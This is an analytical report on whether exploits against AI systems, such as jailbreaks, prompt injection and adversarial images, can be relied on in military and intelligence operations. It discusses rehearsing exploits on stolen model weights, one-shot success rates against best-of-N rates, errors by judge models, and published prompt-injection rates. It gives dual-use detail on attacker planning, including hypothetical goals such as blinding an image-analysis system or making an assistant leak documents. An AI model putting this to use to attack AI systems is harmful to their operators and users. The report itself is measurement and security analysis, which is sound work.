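# Reliability of Exploits Against AI Systems in Planned Military and Intelligence Operations

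## Exploits against AI systems and the question of reliability

An exploit against an AI system is an input, or a sequence of inputs, that makes the system do something its operator meant to prevent. In a well-known, harmless example from 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a school bus with noise too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier labelled it an ostrich. Smith and Ingram (2025) reprint the picture in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* and warn that academic work on such attacks often ignores operational conditions, and that the attacks may fail in the real world.

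That warning matters to anyone who plans a military or intelligence operation around an exploit. A researcher can accept an exploit that works on some attempts, but a planner may get only one attempt, at a set hour, against whatever version of the system is running then. Language models make this harder because they sometimes give different outputs to identical inputs and their operators keep revising them. One remedy is to obtain a copy of the model and rehearse on it in private, though how much this improves reliability depends on what the copy contains.

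### Weights, tokens and the system around the model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The finished model is a very long list of these learned numbers, plus a design for combining them with the input. The numbers determine how the model behaves. They fit in computer files, so anyone with the files, the design and enough hardware can run the model anywhere.

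Some developers publish their models' weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone on the internet can download its parameters. Other developers keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell access, so an outsider could get a copy only by stealing it.

A model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Its context is all the text it is given before it answers, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages, and any retrieved documents. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software, which runs the model and passes text in and out, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again for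 the next token.

Suppose the text so far ends with "The library opens at", and the network gives 0.70 to "nine", 0.20 to "ten", 0.06 to "noon" and 0.04 to everything else together. Out of a hundred runs, about seventy will continue with "nine". Operators can adjust this random draw with settings such as temperature and top-p. NVIDIA's model card for *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), an open-weight model, recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower values favour the most likely tokens. A top-p of 0.95 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95 and discards the rest. In the library example "nine", "ten" and "noon" remain, with a total of 0.96, and the draw among them is still random. A long answer involves hundreds of these draws, and one unusual token early on can change everything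 after it. So an exploit against a language model usually works on some attempts and fails on others, whereas the same classifier gives the altered bus picture the same wrong label every time.

Users rarely interact with a model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines an AI system as an integrated setup that combines one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A filter can block a harmful input before it reaches the model, or a harmful output before it reaches the user. Other software lets the model search databases, keep notes or operate a computer. The deployed system consists of the model, its serving software, system prompt, filters and tools,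 and the data it reads.

### Copies and rehearsals

For example, a public library might put a chatbot built on a commercial language model on its website. The system prompt tells the model to answer questions about loans and opening hours and never to write verse, and a filter blocks any reply that looks like a poem. An exploit here is a message that gets the chatbot to reply with a limerick.

A visitor who types message after message into the library's website until a limerick appears is making a black-box attack, because the visitor only sends inputs to the live system and watches its outputs. The library can read every attempt in its logs.

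The same visitor might also have a copy of the underlying model's weights on a home computer. That computer has no rule against verse, no filter and no loan records, unless the visitor guesses what they look like and rebuilds them. An exact replica would include the library's system prompt word for word, the same filter, loan records, serving software and settings, and the catalogue as it stood that morning. Offline testing means trying an exploit on a copy that the attacker runs. The visitor can send the limerick message to the home computer two hundred times and count the limericks without the library seeing any of the attempts.

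The usual vocabulary of the field sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, which is a slightly different matter. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses white-box for attacks with full knowledge of the system and black-box for attacks with little or no knowledge beyond, perhaps, the ability to send queries. Gray-box covers the ground between, and one of the institute's examples is an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not its training data. A thief who holds copied weights and has never seen the target's filters or system prompt belongs somewhere in that gray range. Calling such a thief a white-box attacker hides the gap between the model and the deployed system. (NIST wrote these definitions for predictive AI, meaning classifiers and the like, so they fit language models only roughly.)

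### Commercial models on classified networks

The US military plans to use AI systems that exploits could target. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on two tiers of network. Impact Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 supports highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department expects the models to help combine data, follow events and make decisions in military operations.

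Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies already had contracts when the announcement was made, while others were still settling details, and that the department had not said when the models would arrive. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described the eight as a mix of open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure firms such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

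Commercial models had already been used in classified work. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven, the military data and targeting software that Palantir supplies, before Anthropic and the department disagreed over limits on the military's use of it. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that Maven had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven's users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

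OpenAI's agreement with the department does not cover military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a new agreement. Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had not released to the public, despite the administration's ban.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) commits the company to a cloud-only deployment and a "safety stack" that it runs itself. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort text and flag forbidden uses, which OpenAI can update. Cleared OpenAI staff also stay involved. Someone who stole only the weights of an OpenAI model would have none of these safeguards.

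For other targets, an adversary would not need to steal the model. Palantir plans to run NVIDIA's open Nemotron models for US agencies on networks isolated from unsecured ones, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. An adversary can download the same family of models, but the download would not include the agency's own adaptations, system prompts or data.

### The argument from stolen weights

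From these facts a planner might reason as follows.

1. A planned operation needs an exploit that succeeds on its first use.
2. Offline trials measure the chance of that success.
3. The copy behaves as the target does.
4. The target stays the same until the attacker uses the exploit.

Therefore stolen weights give planners a reliability that black-box attackers lack.

The one-shot success probability, *p*, is the chance that a single use of a given exploit works under stated conditions. Operational reliability, *R*, is the chance that the first real use works on the target as it stands at that moment. If an exploit works in 190 of 200 trials on an offline copy, the attacker can estimate *p* at 0.95 for that copy. Planners care about *R*, and premises 3 and 4 justify treating it as equal to *p*. Without those premises, the 0.95 estimate applies only to the attacker's copy.

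The conclusion also depends on how limited the black-box attacker's access is. NIST points out that knowledge of a model's parameters can be crucial for stronger attacks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that attacks on image classifiers succeeded more often when prepared on an exact copy of the model than on a substitute. An attacker outside a classified network may have only a substitute, because there is no public page on which to practise. The advantage of an exact copy shrinks where the live system is open to anyone and nobody watches the logs, since many untested attempts can then replace one tested attempt.

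Each premise can also fail on its own. The premise that an operation needs an exploit to work the first time fails if an unsuccessful attempt has only minor consequences, because the attackers can try again. Of the premises, this one depends least on the technology and most on the operation.

Offline trials can measure an exploit's reliability poorly even on a perfect copy of the target system. Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error. The attackers may also count an easier result as a success, such as getting the system to produce part of an output when the operation requires all of it.

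The copy can differ from the target in the model itself or in what surrounds it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, that the military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI has said that it does not give the department models without safety training. Even so, a military version could refuse more or less readily than the public one, and an exploit that works by overcoming refusals would then face different refusals, or none. According to Smith and Ingram, engineers also often store a model's weights at lower precision than was used in training, for example 8 bits per number instead of 32, so that it runs on smaller hardware. This can slightly change its accuracy.

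An exploit's reliability may depend more on the system around the model than on the model's weights. One US official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, was not connected to the official's inbox and offered no way to build agents. An exploit sent by email cannot reach a system like that, however well it works against the weights.

The last premise fails when the operator replaces or alters the target between the rehearsal and the operation. Department policy encourages such replacement. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises a January 2026 memo that sets a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. For example, if a team had stolen Claude's weights at the start of 2026 and spent the spring perfecting an exploit for Maven, by September it would have had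 a well-tested exploit for a model that Maven no longer used.

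## Whether planned operations need an exploit that works the first time

People who write exploits for ordinary software worried about reliability long before language models became targets. In *An Introduction to Exploit Reliability*, on his security blog Isosceles, Ben Hawkes defines reliability as a measure of an exploit's failure rate. An exploit that is 90% reliable fails one time in ten, so its one-shot success probability *p* is 0.90. He is mainly discussing zero-day exploits, which use a flaw that the software's maker does not know about.

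Failure matters a great deal when the attacker wants one particular target and must not alert them, but hardly matters when the attacker can try again or move on to another victim. Failed exploits tend to leave odd traces, such as a hundred missed calls from an unknown number or a phone that restarts just after joining a Wi-Fi network. People who expect to be spied on notice such things. They may move sensitive conversations offline, replace the phone, or take it to experts such as the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. If the experts find the flaw and the maker fixes it, the attacker may lose the exploit.

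The attacker may also get only one good opportunity. The target might click on only one or two malicious links, or stay within range of the attacker's Wi-Fi equipment only briefly. A failure then ends the operation even if nobody notices it. Hawkes learned most of this from conversations with professional exploit developers, who work mostly in secret. His account is better evidence of what attackers fear than of how often it happens.

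A failed exploit against an AI system can be harder to notice than a failed conventional exploit, which often crashes the program. A language model may respond to a failed exploit with only a refusal or an irrelevant answer, which users often see anyway. How much a failure harms the operation therefore depends on the detection probability, *d*, which is the chance that one failed attempt alerts the target's operator. *d* is probably small on a busy public chatbot and larger on a classified network, where any hostile input would suggest that someone had got inside.

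### Operations that can try again

Intelligence agencies that collect broadly can tolerate a high failure rate. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey of Columbia University gives the example of Hafnium, Microsoft's name for Chinese intelligence teams that broke into more than 30,000 Exchange email servers. No single server mattered much to the teams, and they made little effort to hide.

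Nitro Zeus, a US plan against Iran, had no such slack. Healey describes it as a plan to disrupt Iran's air defences on the morning of a larger attack. If the disruption had failed that morning, the aircraft would have met working defences, and success a day later would have been worthless. American commanders want more effects of this kind. The *DSB Report on Future Cyber Warfighting Capabilities of the Department of Defense* (2024), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, calls for US Cyber Command to deliver effects within commanders' time frames. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the board as wanting them "synchronized in timing and tempo".

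Even in war, planners can often wait. Mark Gallagher of the US Air Force and Michael Horta of Cyber Command compare types of strike in the Modeling and Simulation Coordination Office's *Cyber Warfare is no Computer Game* (2013), an issue of a Defense Department journal. A conventional target that pilots cannot hit today stays on the list for the next planning cycle. Nuclear planners fear they will get no second chance, so they separately calculate the probability that the weapon arrives.

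The same division applies to AI systems. A spy service that wants to know what a foreign ministry's AI assistant has read could fail ninety times, learn something from the next ten attempts and consider the month a success, provided nobody at the ministry noticed the failures. But if the service needs a rival's image-analysis system to overlook a convoy on a particular night, an exploit that doesn't work until the next morning is useless.

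### What planners asked for and what they got

The US military is used to having data on how effective its weapons are. In the early 1960s a board of Army and Air Force staff found "gross inaccuracies" in the data on conventional munitions, and in 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a group formed to publish better data. The resulting Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manual (JMEM) lets a planner compute the probability that a given weapon, released under given conditions, destroys a given target. Its figures come almost entirely from weapons tests.

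Gallagher started a counterpart in 2003, during an offensive cyber experiment at US Strategic Command. The part of it that deals with computer networks came to be Cyber JMEM. It borrows its arithmetic from nuclear planning, where analysts multiply the probability that a weapon arrives by the probability that it then destroys the target. The cyber version is

effect expectancy = probability of access × probability of effect

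An operation must reach the target system (access) and then do what it is meant to do there (effect). Gallagher and Horta say that access is typically the difficult part. In a hypothetical operation with a 50% chance of access and a 90% chance of effect once access is gained, the chance of success is 45%. Raising the chance of effect to 99% increases the chance of success to only 49.5%, while raising the chance of access to 70% instead increases it to 63%. Attackers with a copy of the model's weights can rehearse what an input does to the model, which can help with the effect but not with getting the input onto a classified network.

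By 2011 the wider project had produced six planning tools, two of them for cyber operations. One of the cyber tools starts from experts' estimates, whereas the bomb tables start from tests on ranges. The cyber tool's developers struggled to obtain any test data. The military keeps such results secret, since an adversary who learns of a vulnerability can remove it. Small details, such as a software version or an enabled option, can also change the outcome.

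Some officers doubted that cyber operations, which can be fast and improvised, needed tables. Gallagher and Horta answered that nobody consults a manual during a firefight either, but commanders use the data beforehand to decide which rifles their troops carry. They proposed that testers run precise trials in secret and give planners only the overall results. They argued that without such figures, commanders would bomb major targets rather than trust cyber operations against them.

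The data were still missing four years later. In January 2017, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, issued a memorandum about the limited realism of tests on offensive cyber tools. According to *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, the office was then working with the munitions group to identify the data planners would need to predict cyber effects.

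DOT&E's fiscal 2020 report, as C4ISRNET described it, found realistic testing neither routine nor rigorous enough to give commanders confidence that cyber tools would work as designed. Testers needed better access to intelligence on the targets and their defences. An attacker who has a model's weights but has never seen the deployed system lacks much the same information. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2023, reported that the Defense Department was still developing most offensive cyber capabilities without formal operational testing. DOT&E had assessed a small subset itself and warned that the rest might not work as needed. For fiscal 2024, it reported no operational test of Cyber Command's joint warfighting architecture as a whole.

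The findings somewhat weaken the premise that planned operations need an exploit that works the first time. The US military builds offensive tools without measuring their reliability under realistic conditions, so it does not treat measured reliability as a strict requirement, though an untested tool may still work well. The findings are also consistent with commanders who want reliability, cannot get it and choose other means. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that in the transition to war commanders will prefer the certainty of precision strikes to uncertain effects in cyberspace.

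### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, offers a theory of why cyber operations so often disappoint the people who order them. He treats these operations as a form of subversion. Hackers secretly exploit flaws in someone else's system and turn it against its owner, much as a spy might take a factory job in order to sabotage the factory. The owner can usually undo their work on discovering it, so hackers must find a flaw, use it, gain control and produce the effect before anyone notices.

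Maschmeyer argues that this forces a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity combines how severe the effect is with how many targets it reaches. Control is how much the hackers control the target system and the effects of their actions on it. More of one tends to mean less of the other two. For example, a team in a hurry makes mistakes, and a team that spreads to more machines is more likely to be noticed. Stuxnet, the carefully calibrated attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, took five years to develop.

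An exploit's reliability on first use is part of the control attackers have over an operation, and gaining more control usually takes more time. Taking that time is less risky if the attackers have a copy of the target, because they can rehearse on it without exposing themselves to discovery.

Maschmeyer tests the theory on five disruptive operations against Ukraine by hackers whom investigators link to Russia.

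| Operation | Preparation | What the hackers did | What went wrong for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disrupted its computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored service from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of Kyiv | The most damaging technique failed, and power returned in 75 minutes |
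| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled some 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, Russia among them |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted data at about 200 targets | The damage was small and reversible, and most victims were in Russia |

The 2016 attack on the grid is the most useful example for a planner. Sandworm spent twelve months longer on it than on the 2015 attack and built software that could in theory damage equipment. But the hackers missed that the target's control systems read network addresses in reverse order, so their commands became meaningless traffic. Volodymyr Styran, a Ukrainian security expert, told Maschmeyer that the hackers were "just people" who had made a mistake. A team that perfected an AI exploit on copied weights could make the same kind of mistake, for example by not knowing that the real system reformats every document before the model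 reads it.

Sandworm's 2015 attack succeeded partly through luck, because all the power companies it hit had discovered the intrusion months earlier and none had acted. The group could also try again after a disappointment, and it kept attacking Ukraine for years. But its targets learned too, and Ukraine's grid operator restored power much faster in 2016 because it had studied the 2015 attack.

The political scientist Ben Buchanan has suggested that Sandworm staged the 2016 attack to see how its code performed and refine it for later use. If so, the attack was a test and did not need to work. Maschmeyer thinks this unlikely because few groups would spend years on a capability and then use it for no strategic gain, and because a live trial lets future victims fix the flaws it reveals.

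Five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and they differ in target and purpose as well as in preparation time. NotPetya does not fit the theory well, because it took only six months yet did the most damage, cutting Ukraine's GDP in 2017 by about 0.5%. Maschmeyer counts it as a loss of control because it spread to other countries and brought US sanctions on Russia. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024), which draws mostly on the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, gives a more favourable picture. It sorts wartime cyber operations into fifteen categories and finds that many appear to have succeeded and mattered tactically, though none had a systemic effect.

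Healey accepts that the trade-offs exist but doubts that subversion explains them, since American bomber crews over Germany in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control. He would add secrecy as a fourth quantity that attackers can trade against the others. The makers of Stuxnet maximised it, and Hafnium largely ignored it. If attackers can choose how much secrecy to seek, some of them can tolerate a failure that the victim notices.

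In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer argues that a bomb keeps its destructive power even if the victim knows it is coming, but an exploit stops working once the victim has patched the flaw. He adds that discovery still hurt Hafnium, although the group was engaged in espionage, which his theory does not cover. The security firm Volexity spotted Hafnium while it was spying on a small scale. Hafnium then widened its campaign, and Microsoft quickly issued a fix. On the narrower question of whether broad collection can survive a detected attempt, this episode supports Healey, because the group had reached thousands of servers before it lost its way in.

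The two also disagree about effects timed to a strike. Besides Nitro Zeus, Healey cites an Israeli air raid on Syria in which Israel appears to have disabled the air defences by hacking them. Maschmeyer points out that the United States never carried out Nitro Zeus, so nobody knows how much of it would have worked. Israel's aircraft returned safely from Syria, but some aviation analysts think conventional electronic jamming silenced the radars. Timed effects most clearly need an exploit that works on first use, and neither example proves that anyone has had one. Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations become less appealing as the goal becomes more important and urgent, and that they best suit long, low-stakes rivalry.

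### Ways in that need no exploit

Planners may not need an exploit at all. *Rethinking Exploitation in Cyber War*, a paper by Styran and Denys Yashchuk in the proceedings of the cyber conflict conference CyCon 2026, examines how often hackers depend on one. Risky Bulletin's podcast *Between Two Nerds* (2026) described the two as members of Ukraine's cyber security agency. Styran summarises their results in *Exploits Were Never the Point* (2026).

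The researchers went through 46 incident reports on Russian operations from CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, and recorded for each phase whether the report confirmed a software exploit. In 58% of cases the intruders first got in without one, using methods such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails. Once inside, they relied mostly on stolen credentials and the network's own administrative tools. The researchers found no exploits in the phases where intruders kept their foothold, communicated with it and took data out. In 35% of the operations the intruders succeeded without using any exploit.

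Styran and Yashchuk also surveyed 25 professionals who break into networks to test their security. On average, the professionals rated the role of exploits at 7.6 out of 10 for first entry and between 1.5 and 4.6 for later phases. They were right that exploits play a larger role in first entry than in later phases, but they overestimated how often hackers use exploits by 14 to 55 percentage points.

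Other evidence supports this. Styran cites the telecoms company Verizon, which attributes about 20% of breaches to exploits, and the security firm Mandiant, which found exploits in 33% of initial break-ins but only 0.2% of moves from one machine to another. DOT&E found in its 2017 exercises that defenders caught friendly hacking teams much more often when the teams had to bring in unauthorised tools than when they used what was already on the network.

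Styran acknowledges that the reports cover one war and one set of targets. They also cover only detected operations, and the study counted only exploits that investigators confirmed. Both limits could hide the most reliable exploits, which leave the least evidence. The study also uses "exploit" more narrowly than people do when discussing AI, to mean code that attacks a specific software flaw, so it does not count deceptive emails. An input that misleads a language model often resembles a deceptive email more than such code, so the percentages provide little direct evidence about AI systems.

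Attackers usually have a route other than the model. Smith and Ingram argue in their survey that attacking the software around a model is often more practical than attacking the model itself. An intruder with an administrator's password might change what the system displays without giving the model any input. The random draw of tokens and the exact version of the weights would then not matter, and stolen weights would be of little use.

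This is a stronger argument against needing an exploit than against needing first-time success. A stolen password also has to work at the set hour, and its owner may have changed it the day before. If two independent methods each work 70% of the time, at least one works 91% of the time, so a planner with a fallback can accept an exploit that would be too unreliable alone. The gain shrinks if both methods depend on the same way into the network, as they easily could when that network is isolated.

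Styran recommends against exploits when a cheaper path exists, when stability matters more than speed, or when the risk of detection outweighs the value of getting in. He considers them the right choice against a hardened perimeter with no other way in, and under time pressure. A classified military network just before a strike could meet both conditions, and planners would then have the strongest reason to want an exploit that works the first time.

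## Three meanings of a success rate

Researchers who test exploits against AI systems usually report an attack success rate, which often differs from the one-shot success probability *p* that a planner needs. Some researchers count an exploit as successful if it works at least once in hundreds of attempts, and a few count it only if it works every time. The same exploit can score close to 100% by one method and close to zero by another.

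Suppose that each use of an exploit works with probability *p* and that no attempt affects the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

chance that at least one of N attempts works = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the attacker needs success on every one of *k* occasions, the probabilities multiply:

chance that all k attempts work = p^k

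Here are both formulas for a weak exploit and a strong one.

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt works | 20% | 95% |
| At least one of 2 works | 36% | 99.75% |
| At least one of 10 works | 89% | over 99.99% |
| Both of 2 work | 4% | 90% |
| All of 10 work | 0.00001% | 60% |

Given ten attempts, the two exploits have similar chances of working at least once, 89% and nearly 100%. But a planner who could use the weak one only once would have an 80% chance of failure, and even the strong one has only a 60% chance of working ten times in a row.

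The relevant success rate depends on the operation. A spy service that can keep probing a ministry's AI assistant needs only one success. A message that the assistant will read only once has to work the first time. If an image-analysis system will examine ten pictures of a convoy, the exploit has to work on all ten.

Real attempts are rarely as independent as the formulas assume. If a filter blocks a message every time, ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Ten photographs of one convoy in the same light are similar, so an exploit that works on the first will probably work on the rest, and the true chance of ten successes may exceed 60%.

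### Best of 392 against one

Jailbreaks are exploits that get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that some researchers studying jailbreaks had compared different quantities. In 2023, for example, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their own jailbreaking method scored 89% on Llama 2, a model Meta released that year, while an established method scored 31%.

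Huang's team generated one answer per request with the established method. With their own, they generated 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising. If each answer has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. If the chance were the same for every request, about 0.6% per answer would be enough to produce the 89%. Real requests vary in difficulty, so 0.6% is not an estimate of the method's *p*, but it shows how little reliability the headline figure requires. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

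They then repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, sampling 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

A higher temperature reduced the chance of success for many requests and gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked, so the average success rate stayed roughly the same. But the best-of-49 rate rose because a request with a small chance of success on each attempt is much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

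Averages can also hide the exploits a planner would most like to have. For example, two collections of 100 exploits could both have an average success rate of 20%. In collection A, 20 exploits work 95% of the time and the other 80 work 1.25% of the time. In collection B, all 100 work 20% of the time.

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Average one-shot rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share that work at least once in 49 attempts | 57% | over 99.99% |
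| Share that work ten times out of ten | 12% | 0.00001% |
| Best single exploit | 95% | 20% |

Collection B scores far higher on best-of-49, but it is nearly useless to a planner with one attempt, because none of its exploits has more than a 20% chance of working. Collection A contains 20 exploits worth using. The planner would have to find them by testing each exploit repeatedly, and the number of trials depends on how sure the planner wants to be.

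Even collection A may not help, because a test set usually mixes many goals and an operation has only one. The near-certain exploits may achieve things that the operation doesn't need, and some test sets are full of easy goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from another published evaluation, in which models had complied with 31% to 52% of them when simply asked. Some were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

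Chouldechova's team also sent those 160 requests, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in the original evaluation had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judging systems, but it suggests that much of the 88% may have come from the number of attempts, an advantage that an attacker limited to one attempt would not have.

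### Counting only repeated success

A planner might prefer to count only exploits that work every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, proposed counting an exploit as successful only if it passes *k* checks in a row. They had noticed that a jailbreak from a method with a published success rate of 80% could work in only five of ten attempts.

Researchers tried four jailbreaking methods against five open-weight models. A separate judge model decided whether each answer was harmful. As the number of required checks rose from one to ten, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for the most successful method fell from 96% to 80%.

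The drop came from the judge, not the exploits, though it looks like the effect of p^k. The judge was itself a language model whose verdicts were partly random, so it could call the same answer harmful on one reading and safe on the next. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which made its verdicts repeatable, every method scored the same after ten checks as after one. A planner therefore can't use the drop of 12 to 24 points to estimate how often an exploit would fail on a second attempt.

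The noise can be large. In one case, raising the judge's temperature from zero to 1.0 cut a method's success rate after ten checks from 86% to 32%. Monteuuis and colleagues explain this with an example in which seven of ten answers are plainly harmful, three are borderline, and the judge calls each borderline answer harmful half the time. One run could then give a rate of 100% and the next 70%, with the same exploit and answers.

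Another part of the study comes closer to p^k. While generating exploits, the researchers sent each candidate to the target model several times with fresh random draws and kept it only if every answer passed the judge. An exploit with *p* = 0.95 would pass ten such trials 60% of the time, while one with *p* = 0.2 would pass about once in ten million. Requiring ten successes instead of one raised the later ten-check rate by 12 to 30 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from discarding borderline answers that the judge scored inconsistently, rather than from better exploits.

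The study used open-weight models with fairly limited safety training, and Monteuuis and colleagues do not know whether the results carry over to the leading commercial models. The paper is also unclear about its sample, mentioning a set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 prompts in another. With ten prompts, a single changed verdict would move the rate by ten points.

### When the judge is wrong

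A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a one-shot rate:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × p) + (share of failures it mistakes for successes × (1 − p))

If a judge counts 90% of real successes and 5% of failures as successes, the weak exploit's measured success rate would be 22% instead of 20%, and the strong one's would be 86% instead of 95%. The distortion is proportionally largest for exploits that almost never work. With a true *p* of 1%, the measured rate would be about 6%.

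These mistakes matter much more when an attacker makes repeated attempts. Suppose an exploit never works, and the judge has at least a 5% chance of wrongly reporting success on each attempt, independently of the others. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is above 99%, so a best-of-100 score can approach 100% for an exploit that never works.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in practice in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and generated 100 answers to each. They scored the results in three ways and also read answers by hand.

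| Way of judging | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases, counting any answer without one as a success | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3, a language model, with instructions to grade how specific and convincing the answer was | 50% |
| Informal reading by hand | about 42% |

With only one answer per request, all three automated methods had given the same model a score of 0%. With more answers to the same requests, the measured rate rose to between 50% and 100%, depending on the judge. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. The gap between judges may also partly reflect the use of a separate program to pick the best answers for scoring. The reading by hand relied on one person's own criteria, though it largely agreed with Qwen3's verdicts.

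The judges' results differed even more for a jailbreak that translated requests into less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

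No judge was always the strictest. The classifier recorded a 0% success rate for a method based on fictional stories, while Qwen3 recorded 37%. A planner therefore can't correct published figures by reducing them all by a fixed amount.

Even a judge that applied its criteria perfectly might measure the wrong thing, because most jailbreak judges grade text and an operation needs an effect in the world. SecurityWeek described a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that its model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but an answer can discuss a forbidden subject while giving only public information, and a judge could have marked such answers as successes.

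For the convoy, success means an analyst never sees an alert, and for the ministry's assistant, it means a document reaches the spy service. A program can check effects like these more reliably than a judge can grade prose, because the assistant either sends the document or doesn't. But an attack that succeeds in a simulated inbox may fail in a real one, for example if the assistant sends the wrong document or a person has to approve the message.

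### Rates for current models

Some developers now publish success rates for both a single attempt and repeated attempts. Most of these figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page that an AI agent will read. If the exploit works, the agent follows the instruction as though its user had given it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, contains results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The firm used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios. A single attempt on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

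These figures cover known attacks that were not tailored to the model under test. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. It also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The next table shows the results alongside those for two older models. The last column is calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^N, assuming every attack had the same chance of working. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

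| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Many attempts if every case had the one-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

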